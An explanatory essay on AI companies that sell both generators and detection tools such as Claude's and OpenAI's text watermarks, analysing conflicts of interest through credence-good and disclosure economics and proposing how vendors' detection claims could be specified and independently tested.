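# Safety claims from firms that sell both an AI capability and its countermeasure: how to judge them and who could verify them

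## What it means to sell both a capability and its countermeasure

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence also supply tools meant to limit the harm it can do. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, is one of them. Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 puts a watermark, a statistical signal that readers cannot see, into the text it writes, and Anthropic has been adding the same signal to older models. A detector can find this signal using a secret key that Anthropic holds. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, describes the company's detector as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and European civil society groups can ask for access, as can some business customers that have to check their own output. Members of the public can use Anthropic's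 *Check if a file was made with Claude*, a web page that reads labels attached to files but does not check text.

The same company generates the text, marks it and runs the only detector that can read the mark. It is also best placed to know how often the detector misses text written by Claude and how often it flags text written by a person. Outsiders can measure these error rates only if the company gives them access, and the company has a stake in the results.

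A joint supplier is a firm that provides both a capability and a countermeasure, which is a tool meant to limit the harm that capability can do. The countermeasure may be a watermark, a detector, a filter or a defensive product.

### Forms of joint supply

The most common arrangement pairs a generator of text, images or sound with a way of recognising its output. Google does this with SynthID, a family of watermarks from its DeepMind laboratory. In October 2026 it opened its SynthID checking site to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers photos, video and audio. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the companies whose marks the site can read, so Google supplies a countermeasure for its competitors' generators as well as its own. OpenAI,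 the maker of ChatGPT, lets anyone check an image or a sound file for its marks, but only approved organisations can check text, according to its guide for developers, *Content provenance*.

Voice cloning raises the same issue. OpenAI put an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that since July the company's supported audio has carried SynthID and its public checker has accepted audio files. That checker looks for OpenAI's own signals, so it can't help someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned with another company's software. A claim to detect voices cloned with the firm's own product is therefore much narrower than a claim to detect cloned voices.

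In a third, odder form, a company can sell a writing assistant, a detector that flags AI-written text, and a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text so that detectors don't flag it. The humanizer is a countermeasure to the detector, so improving either one makes the other less useful.

In computer security, the capability and the countermeasure can be the same model. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can exploit or repair it. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which has this ability, to partners in a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The choice of customers and the terms of use make such a service defensive. A claim about the service is therefore partly a claim about who gets access and what they do with it, and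 there is no separate detector to test.

*If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, an essay by members of a Global Partnership on AI group, makes a respectable case that firms that build generators are best placed to supply reliable detectors. For instance, only they have the users' prompts, so only they can report how much of an item a human contributed. The group wanted a working detector to be a condition of releasing a generator, and the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to make their output detectable. The case is strongest for watermarks, which a provider normally applies while its model is generating, and weaker for detectors that work without a mark, since anyone can build those. Even a firm that is best placed to build a detector is not necessarily the best judge of how well it works.

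### Three ways to identify AI content

A watermark is part of the content itself. A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. An image watermark is in the pixels and may survive a screenshot.

Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file, usually in the C2PA format, also known as Content Credentials. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains the format. The note can include the company that issued it, the model that made the file and the time. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the note. This metadata can hold more information than a watermark, but it is easily lost. OpenAI says uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove or break it.

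A post-hoc detector guesses from style or statistics whether a machine wrote a text, with no mark or note to look for. It might pick up a fondness for the word "quietly", to use an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Such a detector needs no cooperation from the company behind the generator. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its drawback as inconsistent performance. These detectors do badly on kinds of text absent from their training data, may wrongly flag some groups more often, including non-native speakers, and need retraining as models come to write more like people. Their poor record is weak evidence against watermarks, and good results for a watermark don't show that post-hoc detectors work.

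Providers can also log everything their models write and search the log for matches, though this clearly reduces privacy. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) compared these methods with the requirements of the AI Act and found that none met them all. This is partly because there is a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. A mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing, so a forger can turn a harmless marked passage into a harmful one that the provider is blamed for. Digital signatures resist that kind of forgery, but anyone can remove them. Using both helps, though Puccetti points out that an attacker can still remove the signature and then alter the marked text.

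### How a text watermark is embedded and read

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, the method that Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It works when a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then normally draws one at random. SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities but changes the source of the randomness.

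Take the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which Anthropic uses as an illustration, and suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next. A small version of the procedure goes like this:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key and computes a number from them, the seed. It looks random, but the same tokens and the same key always produce the same seed.
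2. From the seed it computes three scores, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. Say that "grey" gets 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0.
3. The model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities. Repeats are normal; here there might be five of "overcast" and three of "grey".
4. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The first round goes by the first score, so "grey" wins wherever it meets "overcast". The second round goes by the second score, which favours "overcast", and the final goes by the third. Ties fall at random, and the last candidate standing becomes the next word.

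After four different tokens, the scores would differ, and "overcast" might have the advantage. Dathathri and colleagues show that with two competitors in each match, these advantages cancel out when averaged over the seeds, so each word appears exactly as often as it would have without the matches. Their experiments generally used 30 rounds rather than three.

To read the mark, a detector goes through the finished text with the key. At each token it recomputes the seed from the four tokens before it, looks up the scores of the token that actually appears, and then averages all the scores. It does not need the model. In text without the watermark each score is in effect a coin toss, so the average should be close to one half. Watermarked text scores higher, because winning tokens tend to have more 1s. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* puts this as a standard statistical test. With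 *m* rounds, *n* tokens and an average score of *ḡ*, the strength of the evidence is

*z* = (*ḡ* − ½) / √(1/(4*mn*))

which is the distance from one half measured in units of ordinary chance variation. (Detectors in real use can weight the scores in more elaborate ways.)

Short passages are a problem under this formula. If the watermark raises the average score by a fixed amount, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double *z*. In a couple of sentences, chance variation can easily hide the signal or produce a false one.

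Detection fails on predictable text for a different reason. In another of Anthropic's examples, practically every candidate to follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" will be "Mathematica". That word wins the tournament whatever its scores are, so the scores are coin tosses again and the word contributes no evidence. Entropy is the technical term for how much choice the model has. Factual answers and computer code tend to have little of it, code because a wrong symbol can break the program. Proofreading also leaves little evidence, because the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

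*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) measured both weaknesses by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, it did barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with the watermark on and off, so no detector could tell them apart.

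These results are for a method, meaning the published technique. A vendor runs a deployment, with its own keys, settings and thresholds, which can perform quite differently. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its text watermark, which was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at the same 1% target, and in 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. The 80% does not refute the 39%, because the models, the text and the detector all differ. Neither figure can stand in for Claude's, because Anthropic has not published the settings it chose.

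### What a detector's answer means

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an item. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of items not made by the AI system that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer writers but misses more machine text. A vendor that quotes only one rate has therefore said very little, since any detector can catch all AI-made items by flagging everything. Some tools use two thresholds and report the scores in between as uncertain; Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's released text detector works this way.

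The base rate is the share of checked items that are AI-made. It doesn't depend on the detector, but it largely determines how far to trust a flag. If a class hardly used AI, many of the flagged essays may be human-written even if the detector seldom makes a mistake, because there are so many human-written essays it could wrongly flag. If the same detector is used on a site that publishes machine-written articles in bulk, nearly every flag will be right.

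These definitions are harder to apply when a person and a model both worked on a text. A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words, but not who wrote the piece. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of a press office that has Claude tidy or translate a release its own staff drafted and ends up with a document bearing an AI signature. Anthropic says a light proofread will often leave too little signal to detect, while a translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word. Whether a hit on the translated release is a false positive depends on whether the reader wants to know who drafted it or whether a model chose its words. A miss is also ambiguous, and OpenAI tells developers to treat a "not detected" result as missing evidence because the mark may have been lost, the file may predate marking, or another company's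 model may have made it.

### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, a firm checks its own product. Self-certification is the firm's declaration, based on its own tests, that the product meets a standard. In a second-party audit, the customer checks the product, as when a newspaper tests a detector on its own archive before buying it. In a third-party audit, a body other than the firm or its customer checks the product, though the firm may still choose and pay that body.

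These labels identify who checked a claim, but not how much the checker could see. Google's test of whether watermarking makes Gemini's answers worse was first-party. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers across roughly 20 million live responses and found no significant difference. Only Google has the access needed to run that test. The same team also had people compare a smaller model's answers to 3,000 questions. Anyone can download that model, and the team published the data, so outsiders can reanalyze the result. Open data can make a first-party result like this easier to check than a third-party result without it. Nemecek and colleagues are independent of the vendors, but they had no access to a deployed system and could test only the public method.

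A conflict of interest exists when the person or firm making a judgement stands to gain from a particular answer. It is a good reason to ask which tests a firm ran, which results it left out and how it picked its threshold, but it cannot settle whether the tool works. Firms sometimes report findings that go against their own interests. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its own post-hoc detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. A vendor's critics are not automatically reliable either. After Anthropic announced its watermark, a tool that supposedly removed it gathered more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although, as Nemecek and colleagues observe, no one had published evidence that it worked.

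Anthropic said that summer that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Nemecek and colleagues found that this was the one assurance about the watermark that outsiders could test on the product itself, and it held up. This counts only a little in the company's favour, because any customer can inspect the characters and count the tokens. A false statement would have come to light within days, and a firm has good reason to be accurate when it expects to be caught.

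## Working out what the vendor gains and loses

Most claims about a countermeasure are harder to check than a token count. A school that buys a detector for machine-written essays sees which essays it flags, but not how many it missed, and often never learns whether a flag was right. Economists call such a product a credence good because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. They had already distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a shirt, from goods that they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods as a third type in 1973, with repairs as their typical example.

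### How an expert can cheat

A driver who relies on a mechanic both to find the fault in a car and to sell the repair can be exploited. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can do this. The expert can under-treat by giving a cheap remedy to someone who needs an expensive one, over-treat by providing an expensive remedy where a cheap one would do, or overcharge by providing the cheap remedy and billing for the expensive one.

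Evidence from medicine and dentistry supports this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Gottschalk and colleagues later sent a test patient who needed no treatment to dentists, and 28% of the recommendations were for treatment.

How a seller can profitably cheat depends on what the customer can observe. Say a driver can't see what the mechanic did but pays only if the car runs. If a small repair is enough, a dishonest mechanic will do it and bill for a big one, since doing the big one would only add to the mechanic's costs. If the driver asks to keep the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for a repair that wasn't done, and has a reason to do unnecessary work instead.

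In AI detection, under-treatment means supplying a watermark or detector that is too weak. A vendor might set the threshold so high that the detector misses most AI-written text, which also reduces complaints about false flags. Under-treatment is the main worry with a joint supplier, because a weak detector can also protect sales of the generator. Over-treatment means selling checks that the buyer doesn't need, such as a scan of every essay at a school where hardly anyone uses AI. It also includes false alarms that lead innocent writers to pay for a second opinion. Overcharging would mean advertising an advanced detection model but running an older, cheaper one.

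Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest without outside help, but only under three conditions. Customers must be similar, and it must be costly to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another. Also, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert provided, or the expert must be liable when a treatment is too weak. Every earlier study they reviewed assumed verification or liability in some form.

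Buyers of detection may be unable to hold the vendor liable or check its work. A driver notices if the car won't start, but a missed AI essay looks like any other essay, so the buyer sees no failure to hold the vendor liable for. The buyer also can't see which model or threshold the vendor ran. The reassuring result therefore doesn't apply to detection unless somebody supplies the missing evidence, for example by submitting texts whose origin they know, much as the researchers did with their healthy patient.

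### When silence is bad news

Many vendors publish no error rates. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers can learn something from this omission.

Suppose AI-text detectors catch anywhere from 0% to 100% of AI text at the same false-positive rate, with vendors spread evenly over the range. Each vendor knows its own figure and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers assume a silent vendor is average, they will expect its detector to catch 50%. Every vendor above 50% then does better by publishing. The vendors that are still silent average 25%, so those between 25% and 50% now have a reason to publish too. This repeats until only the worst vendors have nothing to gain from publishing. A sensible buyer should therefore treat silence as a sign of a poor product.

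The argument breaks down in several situations:

- If nobody can check the figures, a vendor with a bad detector can publish a good number.
- Publishing may be costly. A test takes money, and details of the settings may help people evade the detector. A vendor with middling results may then stay silent for a legitimate reason.
- Buyers may not know whether the vendor has run a test, so a vendor with bad results can pass for one with no results.
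- Buyers may not think about what silence means. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people were not sceptical enough when the other side withheld information.

Joint supply also undermines the argument because Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller wants buyers to think highly of the product. A company that earns its money from a generator may lose users if they believe its detector works, so it could be staying silent about a good detector.

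### A simple inequality

The choice facing such a company can be written as a simple inequality. It releases a good detector when

*R* + *P* > *L*

where *R* is the value of the reputation it gains, *P* is the penalties it avoids and *L* is the revenue it loses, mostly from users who don't want anyone to detect their use of AI.

*P* depends on the size of a fine and the chance of paying it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks the marking rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If a regulator had a one in ten chance of detecting and punishing a breach, the expected penalty would be at most €60 million.

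*L* tends to rise with the quality of the detector, because a detector that catches more people drives more customers away. *R* is less closely tied to quality, since the public can't easily tell a good detector from a bad one. A company can thus improve its reputation and lose few customers by releasing a weak detector, but may lose too many to justify releasing a strong one.

Outsiders rarely have a figure for any of the three terms, but they can still use the inequality to work out which facts would make a commercial explanation more or less likely. OpenAI is a good test case because it released one text detector and held back another.

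### The classifier OpenAI released

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free post-hoc detector called the AI Text Classifier. Schools and colleges were worried about cheating, and Fortune (2023) presented the tool as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a cheating machine.

OpenAI itself published its classifier's poor results. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the tool flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones in an English test set. In a class where ten of a hundred essays were AI-written, those rates would produce two or three correct flags and about eight false ones. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, worse in languages other than English and sometimes confidently wrong, and told people not to base decisions mainly on its results. OpenAI withdrew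 the classifier in July 2023, citing low accuracy.

At launch *R* was positive because OpenAI could show that it was responding to teachers. No law required a detector, so *P* was about zero. *L* was tiny because the tool missed three in four AI texts, so a student who used ChatGPT had a good chance of escaping detection. The inequality predicts the release, but OpenAI's stated reason, a wish for feedback, predicts it equally well if it was sincere.

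The tool's low accuracy is enough to explain its withdrawal. Lost revenue is harder to accept as the reason, because a tool this weak threatened hardly any sales, so OpenAI had little to gain commercially by removing it, except perhaps an end to the embarrassment.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had also developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text, which was reportedly 99.9% effective. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the project, that the watermark had been ready for about a year and that staff had been debating it for about two. Employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users, according to the Journal passage quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024).

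OpenAI had commissioned research on both sides of that dilemma. A survey in April 2023 found that people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the extract in Willison (2024). But the Journal reported that nearly 30% of loyal ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

The public's support for a detector adds to *R*, but people who favour one don't necessarily pay for ChatGPT. The users' answers bear directly on *L*, and the condition about a rival suggests that the loss depends on what competitors do. If every major provider had to mark its text, users would have fewer alternatives. People don't always do what they tell a survey, so 30% is not a forecast of lost revenue.

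OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI was also concerned that the mark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It added that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false flags across a large volume of text, and that it had put images and audio first because people widely considered them riskier.

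These are serious reasons. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written text in a thousand, checking a million of them produces a thousand false accusations. Nemecek and colleagues point out that users angry about Claude's watermark raised several of the same objections in 2026. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, and its update did not mention the user survey. Nobody outside the company knows which consideration decided the matter.

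The case shows that disclosure theory can mislead. According to both the Journal and OpenAI, the company's text watermark worked well on text that nobody had tried to disguise. But before August 2024, an outsider might have taken OpenAI's silence about the watermark as a sign that it didn't work.

### What changed when the law did

OpenAI moved sooner on other media. In 2024 it began adding provenance metadata to its images and opened a detector for DALL·E 3 images to selected researchers. OpenAI reported that the detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models.

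OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026, alongside the metadata, and for audio in July. Adopting a competitor's method is some evidence that OpenAI wanted a mark other platforms could recognise, since a private one would have given it more control.

OpenAI added watermarks to text last, and with more restrictions. On 5 October it announced that it would start watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU, using its own method, textGrain. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, although business customers using OpenAI's developer interface can switch it on anywhere. OpenAI is working with computer scientists at Cornell, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia to study the watermark's limits.

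The technical objections of 2024 still applied. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Rewording and translation weaken the watermark. The big change was in the law, which raised *P* in the EU and reduced *L* there by placing the same duty on competitors.

The difference between regions is the best available evidence on OpenAI's motives. A watermark on English text is as easy to remove in Dublin as in Boston, so technical weakness cannot by itself explain why the company marks text by default in one city and not the other. According to Rijo, OpenAI says a regional launch leaves room to learn from real use. That is a normal way to introduce a product, but the explanation would become less convincing if the regional limit stayed in place for years and OpenAI never published what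 it learned.

Other companies faced similar technical limits and chose differently. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, before the EU rule applied. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, but says it does so because it lacks a durable way to restrict the mark to one region. Its global coverage therefore doesn't clearly show that it is keener on watermarking.

How large is *L* in practice? Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling Claude subscriptions in protest, but don't say how many cancelled. OpenAI says that earlier tests of watermarking in ChatGPT found no change in negative ratings or other product measures. This is good evidence that the mark doesn't make answers noticeably worse, but weaker evidence about users' fear of detection, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the people in the tests knew about the mark.

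The law has so far produced more marking of AI output than tools for the public to check it. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on both the classifier and text watermarking at OpenAI, was pleased that the EU law passed but disappointed by the lack of effective public detection tools. OpenAI keeps the text detector off the public web because of the risk of misses and false positives. This reason is plausible because teachers might well treat a flag as proof. But the restriction also spares most users from detection, so *L* stays low even where marking is compulsory.

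### Microsoft and the price of security

Microsoft is the closest precedent for a company that sells protection against the weaknesses of its own product. In 2006 it launched Windows Live OneCare, a paid subscription that included antivirus software for Windows. The obvious objection was that a company that earns money from protecting Windows has less reason to make Windows safe.

Rival security firms Symantec and McAfee also complained that year that new protections in Windows Vista shut their products out of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft replied that the protections kept attackers out as well, and later provided approved ways for security products to connect. Both sides had a point. A watermark key creates the same difficulty, because keeping it secret protects it from forgers but also excludes competing detectors.

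Microsoft stopped selling OneCare in 2009 and replaced it with a free antivirus program. The company no longer profited directly from selling antivirus protection to home users, but it later built a large business selling security to organisations. By early 2023 its security revenue had passed $20 billion a year.

In the summer of 2023 it emerged that hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including some at the US State Department and the Commerce Department. The State Department paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed logs of who had opened which messages, and it noticed the intrusion in those logs. Customers on the standard licence did not get the logs and had little chance of spotting the same attack.

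This is close to under-treatment, because customers needed the better logs and many couldn't know this until after an attack. Under pressure from the US government, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give more customers the logs at no extra cost. After the breach, the public knew that Microsoft charged extra for basic evidence of an intrusion, and Microsoft acted as if the damage to its reputation outweighed the income from those charges.

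In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for negligence, and compared the company to an arsonist who sells firefighting services to the victims. His letter concerned RC4, an outdated form of encryption that Windows still supported by default. Hackers had exploited it in a 2024 attack on the hospital group Ascension.

Microsoft replied that it discouraged the use of RC4, which made up less than 0.1% of its traffic. It said that removing RC4 all at once would break many customers' systems, so it planned to disable it by default in some products from early 2026. Compatibility constrains anyone who maintains old software, and it explains the delay without any wish to sell security services. But RC4 can still be dangerous at that level of traffic, because an attacker can request the old encryption on purpose.

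Wyden's comparison implies intent, which the public evidence does not establish. A company can underinvest in the safety of its main product because the security division makes money and nobody is responsible for the revenue that safer defaults would cost. A similar question about intent arises when an AI developer warns about its model's hacking ability and also sells the defence.

### Firms that profit from both sides

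QuillBot, known for its paraphrasing tool, offers both an AI detector and a humanizer. Undetectable AI also sells the two together.

A firm that sells both a detector and a humanizer is in almost exactly the position of the mechanic who diagnoses a fault and sells the repair. False positives can bring in sales, because a student who wrote every word of an essay may run it through the detector as a precaution, get a false flag and pay for a rewrite that the essay didn't need. The seller also has little reason to build a detector that catches its own humanizer's output, since that would show customers that the humanizer had failed.

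None of this proves that any particular company inflates its scores. The companies can reasonably say that honest writers need protection from other people's bad detectors. Outsiders can test for inflated scores by running human-written texts through a company's detector and comparing its false-positive rate with that of a detector whose maker sells no humanizer.

A conflict of interest can also arise from one person's ties to two firms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin). World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives each person a digital credential showing that the holder is a real and unique human. The service is more valuable when people can't tell humans from machines online, and OpenAI's products make it harder to tell them apart.

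OpenAI and Tools for Humanity are separate companies, and their products do different jobs. A World credential can show that a person holds an account, but not that the person wrote what the account posts. A perfect text detector would therefore replace only part of what World offers. There is no public evidence that Altman's stake in Tools for Humanity influenced OpenAI's decisions about watermarks. The stake is still relevant when he talks about the need for proof of personhood, because he could profit if people adopt it.

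### Why joint supply may still be worth having

One remedy would be to separate the two businesses, as many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. But complete separation would make watermarks much less useful, because an outside firm has no key and can't mark the text as the model writes it.

The provider can also fix weaknesses in the mark itself. When OpenAI tested textGrain in the EU's 24 official languages, it detected 69.0% of marked samples in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It then strengthened the mark in the languages with rates below 60%, and detection improved. An independent company could have reported the gap but not strengthened the mark. But the same control would let a provider weaken the mark, and a customer without access to the detector would have trouble noticing.

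A watermark requires the provider's cooperation, but someone else can judge the results. The provider could mark the text and let another body run the detector, or at least test it.

Independent detector companies have commercial interests too. Pangram sells independent detection, and its *AI Watermarking* (2026) calls watermarks useless and independent detection "the only real solution". Pangram says it tested 19 humanizers and that many removed watermarks from text, but it doesn't say which watermarks it used or how it confirmed their removal. It also advertises its detector as 99.98% accurate without saying how often the detector wrongly flags human writing as AI.

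Pangram is right, however, that rewording and translation can remove a text watermark. OpenAI has said the same about its own watermark, although it has an interest in making the watermark look good in 2026. Agreement between companies with opposite interests is better evidence than either company's claim alone.

Watermarks may threaten independent detectors in other ways. If providers mark most AI text and offer reliable checks, schools and publishers will have less reason to pay for an outside detector. SmarterX's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Everything Claude Writes* quotes Chris Penn, of the consultancy Trust Insights, as saying watermarks will probably make outside detectors less accurate by disturbing the patterns those detectors look for. Penn gave no measurements, and his claim is doubtful for the version of SynthID-Text that leaves each word as likely as it would be without a watermark.

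Nor does independence from the generator guarantee honest claims: antivirus companies did not write the viruses, and some still cheated in comparative tests. A buyer should look at the interests of a vendor's critics as well as the vendor's own. These questions cover most of what matters:

1. How much does the vendor earn from the capability, from the countermeasure, and from anything people buy when the countermeasure fails?
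2. Which customers would leave if the countermeasure worked as advertised, and do competitors have to offer the same protection?
3. What penalty does the vendor face, in which countries, and does it depend on how well the countermeasure works or only on having one?
4. Who would notice a miss or a false alarm, and who would bear the cost?
5. Does the vendor behave differently in places or products where the technical problems are the same?
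6. Which results has the vendor kept to itself, and would publishing them help attackers?
7. Do its executives, founders or investors have a stake in another business that gains from the problem?
8. What do the vendor's critics sell?

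## Turning a vendor's assurance into a claim that can be tested

A vendor's interests are a reason to check what it says, but many assurances are too vague to check. If a company promises that its watermark survives light editing and a tester's edits remove the mark, the company can reply that the editing wasn't light. To prove such a promise wrong, a tester needs details that it leaves out, such as how much editing counts as light.

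### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark in August 2026 on a help page that called the mark imperceptible and harmless to quality. The page didn't explain the method, which was the complaint in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026). Anthropic published a longer explanation on 14 August, while thousands of people argued about the watermark online. Nemecek and colleagues condensed the argument into five assurances and four objections. Anthropic's assurances were:

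1. Readers can't notice the watermark.
2. It has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's answers.
3. It adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens.
4. It carries no identifying information, and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat.
5. It survives light editing, although a complete rewrite removes it.

Users objected that:

- the watermark makes the output worse, especially computer code;
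- it secretly identifies users, which allows surveillance;
- it is so easy to remove that it is useless;
- it is practically impossible to remove, so nobody can escape it.

As worded, the last two objections contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues see this as a sign that people were arguing without shared evidence. They point out that published research contradicts both objections, since rewording a text removes watermarks of this kind and light edits mostly leave them detectable. But both objections can be partly right, for different people. A student can remove the watermark by having another model reword an essay, while an office worker who pastes Claude's translation into a letter may have to redo the translation to remove it.

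### Seven questions

A claim is ready to test when it answers these questions:

1. Which model and version does it cover, and with which settings? Anthropic lists 19 models that watermark text. It warns that six older ones may not do so reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.
2. What kind of content does it cover, and in which language?
3. How long is each item?
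4. What has happened to the item since the model produced it?
5. Which detector gives the verdict, and at what threshold?
6. What true-positive and false-positive rates count as success? The tester should fix these before seeing any results.
7. Who ran the test, when, and what did they publish? The date matters because vendors keep changing both their models and their detectors.

The same questions apply to a claim about quality, with a measure of quality in place of the detector. Testing Anthropic's promise of no "practical" impact requires a number for how large an impact counts as practical. Nemecek and colleagues decided what would count as no difference before they tested the public version of SynthID-Text. For instance, a judge comparing marked and unmarked answers should prefer the marked one between 45% and 55% of the time, and the share of working programs should change by no more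 than five percentage points. Stating these limits lets others dispute them. Some programmers may find five points too generous, especially as the team measured a loss of about three points on one model.

A test also has to measure the effect that people are worried about. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version of SynthID-Text they tested makes repeated answers to the same question somewhat more alike. An advertising agency that asks for fifty slogans might mind this, but a test that compares answers one pair at a time would not detect it.

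### Specifying "survives light editing"

Nemecek and colleagues summarized the claim as "survives light editing". Anthropic's own wording, in its August post, was more cautious: "Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely". Almost no test could refute this. Even if the detector missed nine out of ten lightly edited texts, the sentence could still be true, because each text might contain a faint trace of the watermark.

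The first problem is that "light" could mean correcting typos, swapping words for synonyms or cutting a paragraph. Even a percentage is not enough, because the position of the changes matters. With the four-token seed described earlier, changing one token spoils the evidence from that token and the next four. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens, scattered at random, the chance that any given token and the four before it are all intact is 0.9⁵, so the text keeps about 59% of its evidence. If the editor instead rewrites only the final 10% of the text, about 90% of the evidence remains.

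The threshold matters as much as the editing. Suppose that the strength of the evidence, *z* in the earlier formula, averages 4 for a set of watermarked passages. The scattered edit lowers the average to about 2.4. If individual passages vary around the average as ordinary chance would have it, a detector flags these shares of them:

| Unmarked text wrongly flagged | Marked text flagged before editing | Marked text flagged after editing |
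|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 9% |

Both rows use the same watermark and editing, so a survival rate means little without the threshold. These figures are only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published its threshold or the number of earlier tokens its version uses.

A full specification might read like this, with invented numbers:

> Claude Opus 5.5, at its default settings, writes 1,000 news reports in English, each 400 tokens long. Software replaces a random 10% of the words with synonyms. Anthropic's detector flags at least 80% of the edited reports, at a threshold that flags no more than 1% of human-written news reports of the same length. A university laboratory runs the test in January 2027 and publishes the texts and their scores.

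If the detector flags only 700 of the 1,000 reports, the claim is false. A vendor that finds 80% too ambitious can claim 60% instead, which is still more informative to a buyer than "survives". Software can easily repeat the edits, but people don't edit by swapping random words, so a second test could use reports corrected by human copy editors.

The specific claim is also much narrower. A school that wants to check essays can't rely on a result for news reports and would need the same test run on student writing.

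### Who could run the test

Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed statements by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some of them with public tools. Testing others requires the vendor's help, such as providing pairs of answers written with the watermark on and off, or a detector that reports a score instead of a yes or no. A few can't be tested until there are bodies that can audit the vendor. Which group a statement falls into often depends on whether it is about the published method or about Claude.

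| Anthropic's assurance | Users' objection | Who can test the method | Who can test Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers can't notice the mark | None | Anyone | Outsiders with Anthropic's help |
| No practical impact on quality | It makes the output worse | Anyone | Outsiders with Anthropic's help |
| No hidden characters or extra tokens | None | Not relevant | Anyone |
| No identifying information | It secretly identifies users | Not relevant | An audit body that doesn't yet exist |
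| Survives light editing but not a rewrite | Too easy to remove; impossible to remove | Anyone | Outsiders with Anthropic's help |

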